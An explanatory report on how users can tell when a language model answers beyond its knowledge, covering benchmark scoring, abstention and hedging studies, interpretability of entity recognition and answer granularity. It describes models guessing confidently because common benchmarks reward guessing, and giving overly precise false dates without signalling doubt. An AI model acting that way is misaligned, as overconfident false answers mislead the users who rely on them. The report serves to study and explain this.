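# How to tell when a language model is answering beyond what it knows

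## What does it mean for a model to answer outside its competence?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and many people now ask them factual questions. Much of what they answer is right, but some of it is false. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call that statement a hallucination. A model's competence is the range of questions it answers reliably, and research papers usually call the edge of that range the knowledge boundary. Users cannot see this boundary, only the answer and the conversation around it. In this report, a sign is anything observable there that might separate wrong answers from right ones.

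### How a model produces an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, usually from among the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces many false answers to this stage, in which nobody labels the sentences true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

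Language models learn to write fluently far more easily than they learn facts. Spelling and matched parentheses follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so errors in them disappear as models grow. Birthdays follow no pattern, and OpenAI compares learning them to a task in image recognition. Given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to sort them, but if each label is the pet's birthday, even the most advanced algorithm will make errors. A language model that has seen a person's birthday once or never can still write a sentence stating one, because it has learned what such sentences look like. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday and doctoral dissertation title of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper behind their article, it gave three different answers to each question, all wrong.

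Virginia Commonwealth University Libraries warns that factual answers generally sound just as plausible when they are wrong as when they are right. The University of Pittsburgh's *How to Spot and Avoid GenAI Hallucinations* goes further and says that generative AI has no "tell" at all. Both sources offer advice, and neither reports a measurement. Researchers can test whether wrong answers really look the same as right ones.

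### Where competence ends

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, defines the idea formally. It treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs that covers all the ways of asking for the same thing. A model passes on a pair if it gives the right answer a probability above a threshold ε. If it passes on every phrasing tested, the knowledge is safely within the boundary. If it passes on only some, the model has the knowledge, but whether it produces the answer depends on the wording of the question. If it fails on all of them, the model lacks knowledge that people have. Finally, no human knows the answer to some questions, so there is no pair to test.

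The edge of a model's competence is uneven because wording matters. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a frontier that depends on the task, the domain and the prompt. A right answer doesn't prove competence, since a model that guesses a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. An answer outside a model's competence can therefore be right, although it is much more likely to be wrong than one within it.

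The clearest case of a question outside a model's competence is one about a rarely documented fact, such as Kalai's birthday. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

The cutoff date of the training data also limits what a model knows. A model whose data end in 2025 has no record of who won an election in 2026. Its usable knowledge may end even earlier than the official cutoff. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites work finding that LLaMA 2, a Meta model with training data up to 2022, tended to answer with information from years such as 2019.

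Some questions can't be answered correctly, however much training a model has had. "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won two, and the only good response is to reject the premise. Other questions are sound but nobody can answer them, such as what Shakespeare ate on the day he finished *Hamlet*. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever the model's size and however well it searches and reasons, because some real-world questions are unanswerable.

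Finally, the task may be beyond the model's skill even though no fact is missing. *Exploration 5.1*, an Oregon State University course page, uses arithmetic as an example: 1+1=2 occurs in the training text, but a long calculation almost certainly does not, and a model working in text alone often gets it wrong. Many chatbots now avoid this by running a program to do the sum, but models still attempt harder problems that are beyond them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models by letting them either solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system, and reports that models tend to overestimate what they can do. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises a theoretical argument that for any computable model one can construct questions it gets wrong, and that computationally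 hard problems are especially risky. The argument proves that such failures exist but does not show how often an ordinary user will meet one.

All of this depends on whether the system can look things up. A closed-book answer comes from the model's training alone. For a search-backed answer, as Baylor University Libraries explain, the system searches for relevant web pages, summarises the results and links to the pages it used, which makes the answer easier to check. Users can't always easily tell which kind of answer they are reading, so OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises them to look for the search icon in the input bar or for web sources cited in the response. Search can help the system answer questions about recent events and many obscure facts, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer, and it can fail when a paywall or a technical fault blocks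 a page the system needs.

### Three signs, and why they suit people better

Checking a claim against a reliable source would settle most cases, but it takes time, and judging an answer without one takes expertise that the person asking often lacks. *How people check Claude's work* (2026) reports Anthropic's interviews with 129 people who had registered for its AI courses. Lack of subject expertise was the top barrier to judging an answer, ahead of time pressure. The interviewees were self-selected and mostly experienced users, so newcomers may well find it even harder. Signs that a model is answering beyond what it knows are attractive because they seem to require neither a source nor expertise.

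Three warning signs recur in the advice that users receive: the answer is vague, its citations are missing or false, or it fails under follow-up questions. All three appear in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a student guide from the library of the Justice Institute of British Columbia, a Canadian college. The guide warns that chatbots may mention sources vaguely or not at all, and that their content may be vague and lack depth. It advises students to treat an answer without sources as unverified, lists fake books and self-contradiction as red flags, and recommends follow-up questions when something feels off.

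This is sensible advice when applied to people. Someone who does not know a date usually realizes this and gives a vaguer answer, such as "some time in the nineties". Inventing a journal article takes effort, and being caught would be embarrassing. A person who bluffs also has to remember each invention while making up the next, so a few more questions may be enough to expose the bluff. The University of Florida Business Library's *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* says that people often show hesitation when they are wrong, whereas AI typically states its errors with high confidence. The page gives no data and credits ChatGPT and Gemini with assistance, so it is better read as a statement of the common view than as evidence for it. The view is understandable, though, because a language model can generate an exact date as easily as a vague one and a false reference as easily as a real one, and it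 has no reputation to protect. It also does not need to remember what it made up, because its earlier answers normally remain in the text from which it predicts the next one.

The advice is inconsistent. TechRadar's *5 signs that ChatGPT is hallucinating* agrees that untraceable citations and contradictory follow-ups are warning signs, but instead of vagueness it lists "strange specificity", meaning precise names and dates with no source. The University of Pittsburgh also tells readers to cross-check oddly specific details. Wrong answers may sometimes be too vague and sometimes too precise, but a reader who follows all of this advice will end up suspecting many correct answers.

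### A sign as a diagnostic test

A symptom that most patients show is of little use in diagnosis if most healthy people show it too. Medicine has a standard way of dealing with this problem, which uses three numbers. Applied to a model's answers, the hit rate is the share of wrong answers that show a given warning sign, the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that show it, and the base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. Stories about chatbot errors bear at most on the hit rate, because they leave out the right answers that showed the same sign.

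Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the sign appears in half of the wrong answers and a fifth of the right ones. It then appears in 260 answers, of which 100 are wrong and 160 are right. An answer with the sign therefore has about a 38% chance of being wrong, up from 20% for all answers, but is still more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 740 answers without the sign, 100 are also wrong, so its absence lowers the chance of error only to about 14%.

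In general, with hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the chance that an answer with the sign is wrong is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

and the chance that an answer without it is wrong is

(1 − *h*)*b* / ((1 − *h*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*)).

The base rate has a large effect on both, and it varies widely between models and kinds of question. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and gave no specific answer to 1%. Another 2025 model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to 52%. Of the answers each model gave, about 76% were wrong for o4-mini and about 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Models guess so readily in large part because of how developers train and grade them. According to OpenAI, some models come close to 100% accuracy on tests of this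 type. The table applies the same hypothetical sign, with its hit rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 20%, at four base rates.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Chance of error if the sign appears | Chance of error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 3% |
| 20% | 38% | 14% |
| 54% (gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA) | 75% | 42% |
| 76% (o4-mini on SimpleQA) | 89% | 66% |

In the bottom row, two out of three answers without the sign are wrong, while in the top row almost nine out of ten answers with it are right. The table is also based on the generous assumption that the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same across sets of questions, which there is no particular reason to expect.

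### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

A sign that is either present or absent has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Other signs come in degrees, such as a model's statement that it is 70% sure, and such a score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so that 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets eight right and states 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but a user can't use the score to find the two errors because every answer has the same one. A second model also gets eight right, but states 60% confidence for each right answer and 55% for each wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since all its answers at 60% were right and all its answers at 55% were wrong.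 But its discrimination is perfect, and a user who knew that the dividing line was between 55% and 60% could catch every mistake.

Yang and colleagues found a real case close to the first of these. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether it could solve a mathematics problem before answering it, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. After one form of training, the model predicted success on 82.4% of the problems, close to the true figure of 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its individual predictions were correct, slightly worse than the 81.8% it would have scored by predicting success every time. A different training method, based on reinforcement learning, raised the share of correct predictions to 87.8%.

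The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one flags every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

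AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. Researchers use other measures for that, such as the expected calibration error and the Brier score, which also reflects discrimination. AUROC can also be computed for a sign that is either present or absent, in which case it equals 0.5 + (*h* − *f*)/2, or 0.65 for the hypothetical sign above. This value is the same in every row of the table because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. For the same reason, a user cannot work out from AUROC alone how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

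## Does a model say so when it does not know?

The plainest signs that a question lies outside a model's competence are abstentions and hedges. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", and many researchers also count a request for missing information as abstention. A hedge is a weaker sign, a word or phrase such as "I think" or "probably" that expresses doubt about a claim without changing it. A model can also give a less specific answer, or state its confidence as a percentage if asked, but those signs raise separate questions. Users can easily notice abstentions and hedges, but these are useful only if models produce them when they should.

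### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper from OpenAI, shows that this scoring rewards guessing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above zero. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than the one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

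A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose an examiner wants an answer only when the chance of its being right exceeds some threshold *t*. OpenAI proposes to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold.

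With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70% it loses 0.2 points, and at 75% it makes no difference whether it answers. The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to 67%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the correct figure. The table shows the average score of an answer under four penalties.

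| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points if only right answers count. If each wrong answer also subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −0.04.

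India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. But when OpenAI's researchers looked at ten popular AI benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Human ratings may also discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

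The argument proves that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not that this is why models guess, since developers can train for other things as well. OpenAI itself says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. If so, models whose developers care more about abstention should abstain more often, and rates should differ widely between models.

### How often models decline a factual question

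Models differ widely in how often they say they do not know. Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA without mentioning any scoring rule. The shares below are calculated from their published average scores, with and without a penalty, and each may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
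|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro almost never did. Gemini's answers were still much more likely to be right than Claude's, because Gemini knew more of the facts. Claude also declined many more questions than GPT-5 or Grok 4, but the answers it gave were not much more likely to be right than theirs. Frequent abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model's remaining answers are correct. The researchers ran all four models at default settings and did not design the test as a ranking, so small differences between the models are not meaningful.

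The same experiment shows why a developer might hesitate to make a model more cautious. The researchers had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted. With this simple safeguard, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to about 14% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore score the safer system lower.

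Telling a model how its answers will be scored helps somewhat. The researchers next stated the scoring rule in the question, for example that abstaining would earn half a point. On the equivalent scale, where a wrong answer loses a point, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more often as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but not often enough. When the rule made answers worthwhile only above 75% confidence, all four models scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering, and the same happened at 90%. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

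AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis, provides more recent figures. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, with abstentions making up the rest. Live in the Future, a website that relays the results second-hand, puts this rate at 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all models from earlier in 2026. The share of all questions answered wrongly is much lower for GPT-5.5, at about 37%. The same site gives the model an accuracy of 57%, so it failed on 43% of the questions, answering 86% of those wrongly and abstaining on the rest, which is roughly 6% of the whole test.

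If these second-hand figures are right, Claude Opus 4.7 declined almost two thirds of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-5.5 declined about one in seven. What a user can infer when a model answers without saying it doesn't know therefore depends on the model, and few users will know how often theirs declines such questions.

### How a model recognises a name

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal trace of what it does and does not know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trace for names in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared films, cities, songs and sports players that a model could recall facts about with others that it could not. Across all four types, some features were active mainly for known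 names and others mainly for unknown ones.

The researchers then changed these features artificially to test whether they affect the model's behavior. When they strengthened a feature for unknown names, the chat version of the model began to refuse questions about people it knew. When they strengthened a feature for known names, it stopped refusing and invented facts about names it did not know. The features therefore help determine whether the model answers.

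Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them and the model answers. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers had made up. When they switched on the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

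The mechanism can also misfire without interference from researchers. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Anthropic attributes this to the familiar name suppressing the model's default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written. The signal tracks whether the model recognises a name, which is different from whether it knows a particular fact about that person. If other models work similarly, they should admit ignorance more often about complete unknowns than about obscure details of people whose names they recognise.

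Both studies examined small or older models. Anthropic's method also gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the default refusal is probably part of a larger process.

### Questions that have no answer

A different kind of test uses questions that no model should answer outright. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 of them. Some have a false premise or no known answer, some depend on personal opinion or on events after the training cutoff, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, one question about how much prednisone to give a dog specifies 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. The researchers counted a response as an abstention even if it only expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. They classified responses with a small language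 model, which matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

How often the 20 tested models abstained when they should have depended heavily on the kind of question. They did so almost always on a set of well-known unknowns and almost never on a set of medical questions. The average was almost the same for versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models contain more knowledge, but on this evidence they are not much better at detecting defective questions.

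Training for reasoning made models less likely to abstain. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and developers usually train it by rewarding correct results in mathematics and programming. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics, where they had received extra training. When a question left out necessary information, they often supplied it themselves. One of the two, s1.1, gave more right answers when the researchers let it reason for longer, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

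The working often contained doubts that the final answer left out. A user could look for these doubts, but when the researchers counted them as abstentions, they also flagged more questions that had good answers. This happened especially with s1.1, which its developers had trained to keep interrupting and criticising itself.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct results, as one would expect from OpenAI's incentive argument. It had generally risen in the earlier stages, including one that trained the model on preferences between answers, although it got worse for questions with missing details. That counts somewhat against the idea that preference training always favours confident answers. The effect presumably depends more on which answers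 the preferences reward than on the training method.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had time to respond, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The comparison between each reasoning model and its parent remains more useful because it isolates the effect of one form of training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy. Instructions describing when a model should not answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little increase in needless refusals.

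A model may also answer a question without mentioning a problem that it can identify when asked directly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When the researchers asked whether an ambiguous question was ambiguous, most models said yes 60% to 80% of the time. When they asked only the question itself, the models answered it more than 95% of the time, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in at most about 5% of cases. The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages.

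The title overstates what the models knew. Most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls most questions ambiguous will get most of the ambiguous ones right even if it can barely tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising around 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. There is a gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it, but part of what looks like recognition is a general tendency to find fault with questions when asked to.

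In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations show that a question is unanswerable. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations just before the model starts to answer, on six recent open models. On questions from the same dataset, the probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one set of incomplete mathematics problems also worked on another, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.97.

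The signal was much less general than those figures suggest. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, did little better than chance on one of the sets of incomplete mathematics problems. They may also have relied partly on wording, since a classifier given only the words of such questions, not the model's activity, reached 0.94. In conversations that revealed the necessary details one at a time, probes trained on single questions usually signalled one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. When the researchers used probes to make models abstain, the models did better than with no help but worse than with a one-line instruction to abstain, which any user can type.

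### Do hedges mark the guesses?

Most wrong answers come without an outright admission that the model doesn't know, but their wording could still show doubt. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), an early test of this, compared how decisively a model phrased an answer with how consistently it gave that answer when asked repeatedly. Models of the GPT-4 and first Gemini generation nearly always sounded decisive, even when their repeated answers conflicted. When told to express uncertainty, they added hedges that were only weakly related to how inconsistent their answers were.

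More recent models hedge slightly more usefully. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version that left out its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers recorded whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention, and whether an answer contained an unprompted hedge.

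The models almost always answered the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete ones, and when they did answer, 52.0% of the answers were wrong. The 33.7% is far higher than the rate of clarification Su and Cardie found, probably in part because a question about "this chief" is more obviously incomplete than one about who played Annie. When the models answered an incomplete question, they usually picked a chief without saying so, and only 27 of the 471 answers stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing.

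Across both versions, 57.4% of the answers to specialist questions were wrong, against 34.0% for general ones. The gap was at least 21 percentage points in every model. This is consistent with models being less competent on specialist subjects, but the difference in benchmarks might also explain it. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions chosen to provoke common misconceptions. Another 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, but they do not explain the gap, since the error rates without them were 54.5% and 28.6%.

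The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers (the hit rate) and 11.1% of their right ones (the false-alarm rate). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The wording, rated on a three-level scale of certainty, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

Hedged answers were thus more likely to be wrong, but three out of four wrong answers had no hedge. The error rate in this test was also high, at about 44% of all answers. If the model hedged the same shares of its wrong and right answers on easy questions, where only 5% of answers are wrong, a hedged answer would have about a 10% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 4%, so a "probably" would be no reason to discard an answer.

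When a question did not make clear which person or thing the user meant, the models could only guess, but their wording usually did not show it. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Several features of the study may have made hedges look like a weaker sign of error than they are. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged expressions of doubt, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting. They also counted "likely" and "generally" as plain statements, so some answers classed as unhedged would seem hedged to readers. The share of wrong answers without a hedge varied by model; it was 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B and 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The test included none of the leading commercial chatbots.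 Even so, a finer scale would have to perform far better than this one before users could rely on the wording to find errors.

### Saying "unsure" while holding the answer

A model can also say it is unsure when it has some knowledge of the answer. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked nine open models for facts and allowed them to answer "unsure". In some cases, the models gave "unsure" the highest probability and the right answer, or part of it, the second highest.

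To measure how much knowledge these responses were hiding, they blocked "unsure" and similar responses so that the model had to give its next choice. On questions about the most popular tenth of the entries in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, so the blocked responses had hidden about half of what it could get right. Most other models gained much less. For example, Llama 3 8B rose from 9.8% to 13.6% and Qwen2 72B from 17.3% to 20.1%.

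The researchers also make a larger claim, on weaker evidence, that Llama 3 8B knew much more than its answers showed. They report that the right answer was among its five most probable tokens for 57.9% of the questions. But they counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the right answer, as many wrong answers would. Even a correct token far down the list is of little use if the model cannot distinguish it from the tokens ranked near it. The blocking experiment is better evidence because it counts only answers the model gave.

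It also shows that those extra right answers came with many more wrong ones. More than half of Llama 3 8B's responses to the DBpedia questions had been "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative, and blocking them raised its accuracy by less than four percentage points. So when the model answered "unsure", it usually had no right answer to give. AbstentionBench, which tested larger and somewhat newer models, similarly found that when a model did abstain, the question usually called for it. A model's admission that it does not know deserves more trust than the absence of one, though with some models it is worth asking for a best guess and checking it elsewhere.

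## Is a vague answer a sign that the model does not know?

Advice to users often lists vagueness as a sign of an unreliable answer. Vagueness is easy to confuse with hedging. Asked when Albert Einstein was born, a model could answer "14 March 1879", "probably 14 March 1879" or "1879". "Probably" is a hedge, whereas "1879" is vague because it gives less detail, without expressing any doubt. Researchers call the precision of an answer its granularity, which is fine if the answer gives the day and coarse if it gives only the century. Ellinger and Groh (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* that a hedged date leaves it unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

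*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a claim by the possibilities it leaves open. "14 March 1879" leaves open one day, and "1879" leaves open 365. "I don't know" leaves open every possibility, so abstention is the extreme case of vagueness.

A vague answer can be a sign that a model does not know only if models become vaguer when they are unsure and stay precise when they are sure. People often do this, for well-understood reasons.

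### Why people become vague when they are unsure

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he divided this expectation into several maxims. A University of Washington handout summarises the two that matter here. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be informative, but no more than the conversation requires. Under the maxim of quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

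These maxims conflict when a speaker knows only part of what someone asks for. Suppose a witness saw a red car drive off but did not recognise the make. "A red Toyota" would be more informative than "a red car", but the witness has no evidence that the car was a Toyota. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Implicature* holds that cooperative speakers put quality first, so they leave out the detail. A listener can then infer that the witness probably doesn't know the make, because they would have named it if they did.

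A vague answer is a sign that the speaker doesn't know the details only if the speaker cares more about being right than about sounding complete, and only if the listener wanted them. A speaker who knows a detail may leave it out because nobody needs it.

### Do models become vague about unfamiliar names?

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether language models behave like Grice's cooperative speaker. The paper uses "Gricean retreat" to mean moving from a specific claim to a more general one. For example, someone who does not know which town the cyclist Allan Peiper comes from can say "somewhere in Australia".

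The researchers collected eight kinds of facts from Wikipedia, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, for example "Allan Peiper was born in", and sometimes added a description of the subject. They also had another model invent similar names to replace the real ones, so that Peiper's replacements sounded Australian too.

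They tested Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could check how often the names occurred in it. In samples of each kind of fact, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main part of the text, depending on the kind, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

The researchers then trained two probes on the models' activations. One used the activations at the end of the name to predict whether the name was real or invented, and it reached AUROCs above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. The other used the activations just before the model completed the sentence to predict whether the completion would be specific, like "Victoria", or generic, like "a region in Australia". It was no better than chance in the early layers but did well in the later ones.

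In the completions themselves, vagueness was not connected to a lack of knowledge. The models overwhelmingly gave specific completions for invented names as well as real ones, although no specific birthplace can be correct for a person who does not exist.

One possible explanation is that a model's first word limits how it can finish the sentence. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability each model gave to complete endings, some specific and false, others generic and true, such as "his hometown". The smallest models gave the generic endings higher probability, but the larger ones gave higher probability to the specific falsehoods, and the difference was greater when the sentence came with a longer description.

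This second test is less convincing than the first. Hardly anyone writes that a man "was born in his hometown", so a model that has learned normal English should give the phrase a low probability whatever it knows about the man. The labels may also have missed some retreats to vague answers, because named places counted as specific, even ones as broad as "Australia".

The bigger limitation is the choice of models. Pythia dates from 2023, and its largest version has 12 billion parameters. These are also base models, trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants. In a biography, the name of a place nearly always follows "was born in". The experiment shows how the models behave after pretraining, and later training could in principle change that.

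### Right year, wrong day

Models with that later training have often kept the habit. In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024). Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born in December 1958, so all three dates were wrong, but the model could have answered correctly with just "1958".

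An ordinary test would have marked "1958" wrong too, because it compares each answer with a single reference. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), a test that lists correct answers to each question from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any item, and a separate informativeness score falls with each step down the list.

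Two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, answered about 12,000 such questions. When the larger version answered in the usual way, it was mostly either precisely right or wrong. Of its answers, 49.5% matched the most specific item, only 5.6% matched a less specific one, and 44.9% matched none.

The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common. For the smaller version of PaLM 2, coarse but correct answers rose from 5% to 20% of the total, and errors fell from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Accuracy also no longer fell steeply as the subjects became more obscure. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models had coarse knowledge even of very obscure subjects. They acknowledge that some of this may be luck, since anyone can guess "Russia" for a person with a Russian-sounding name.

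Ellinger and Groh found the same habit in more recent open models. They asked the models for the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people with Wikipedia articles. Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, got 38% of the dates right. When the researchers cut its dates down to the year, 75% were right, so nearly three in five of the dates they had marked wrong contained the right year. Some of those dates may have been fully correct, because the researchers marked an exact date wrong if their reference, Wikidata, recorded only the year.

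For the much larger Gemma 4 31B, the same cut raised accuracy from 50% to 83%. These models had often given a day when they were reliable only about the year.

### How precise should an answer be?

Cutting every date to the year has a cost, because it throws away the days that the model got right. Ellinger and Groh measure this trade-off with a score they call utility. They start from a window of 1,000 years and ask how far an answer narrows it. A correct answer that covers *w* years scores

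log(1000/*w*) / log(1000 × 365).

A correct day scores 1 and a correct year scores log(1000)/log(365,000), or about 0.54. "I don't know" scores 0. Any wrong answer scores −1, however vague it is.

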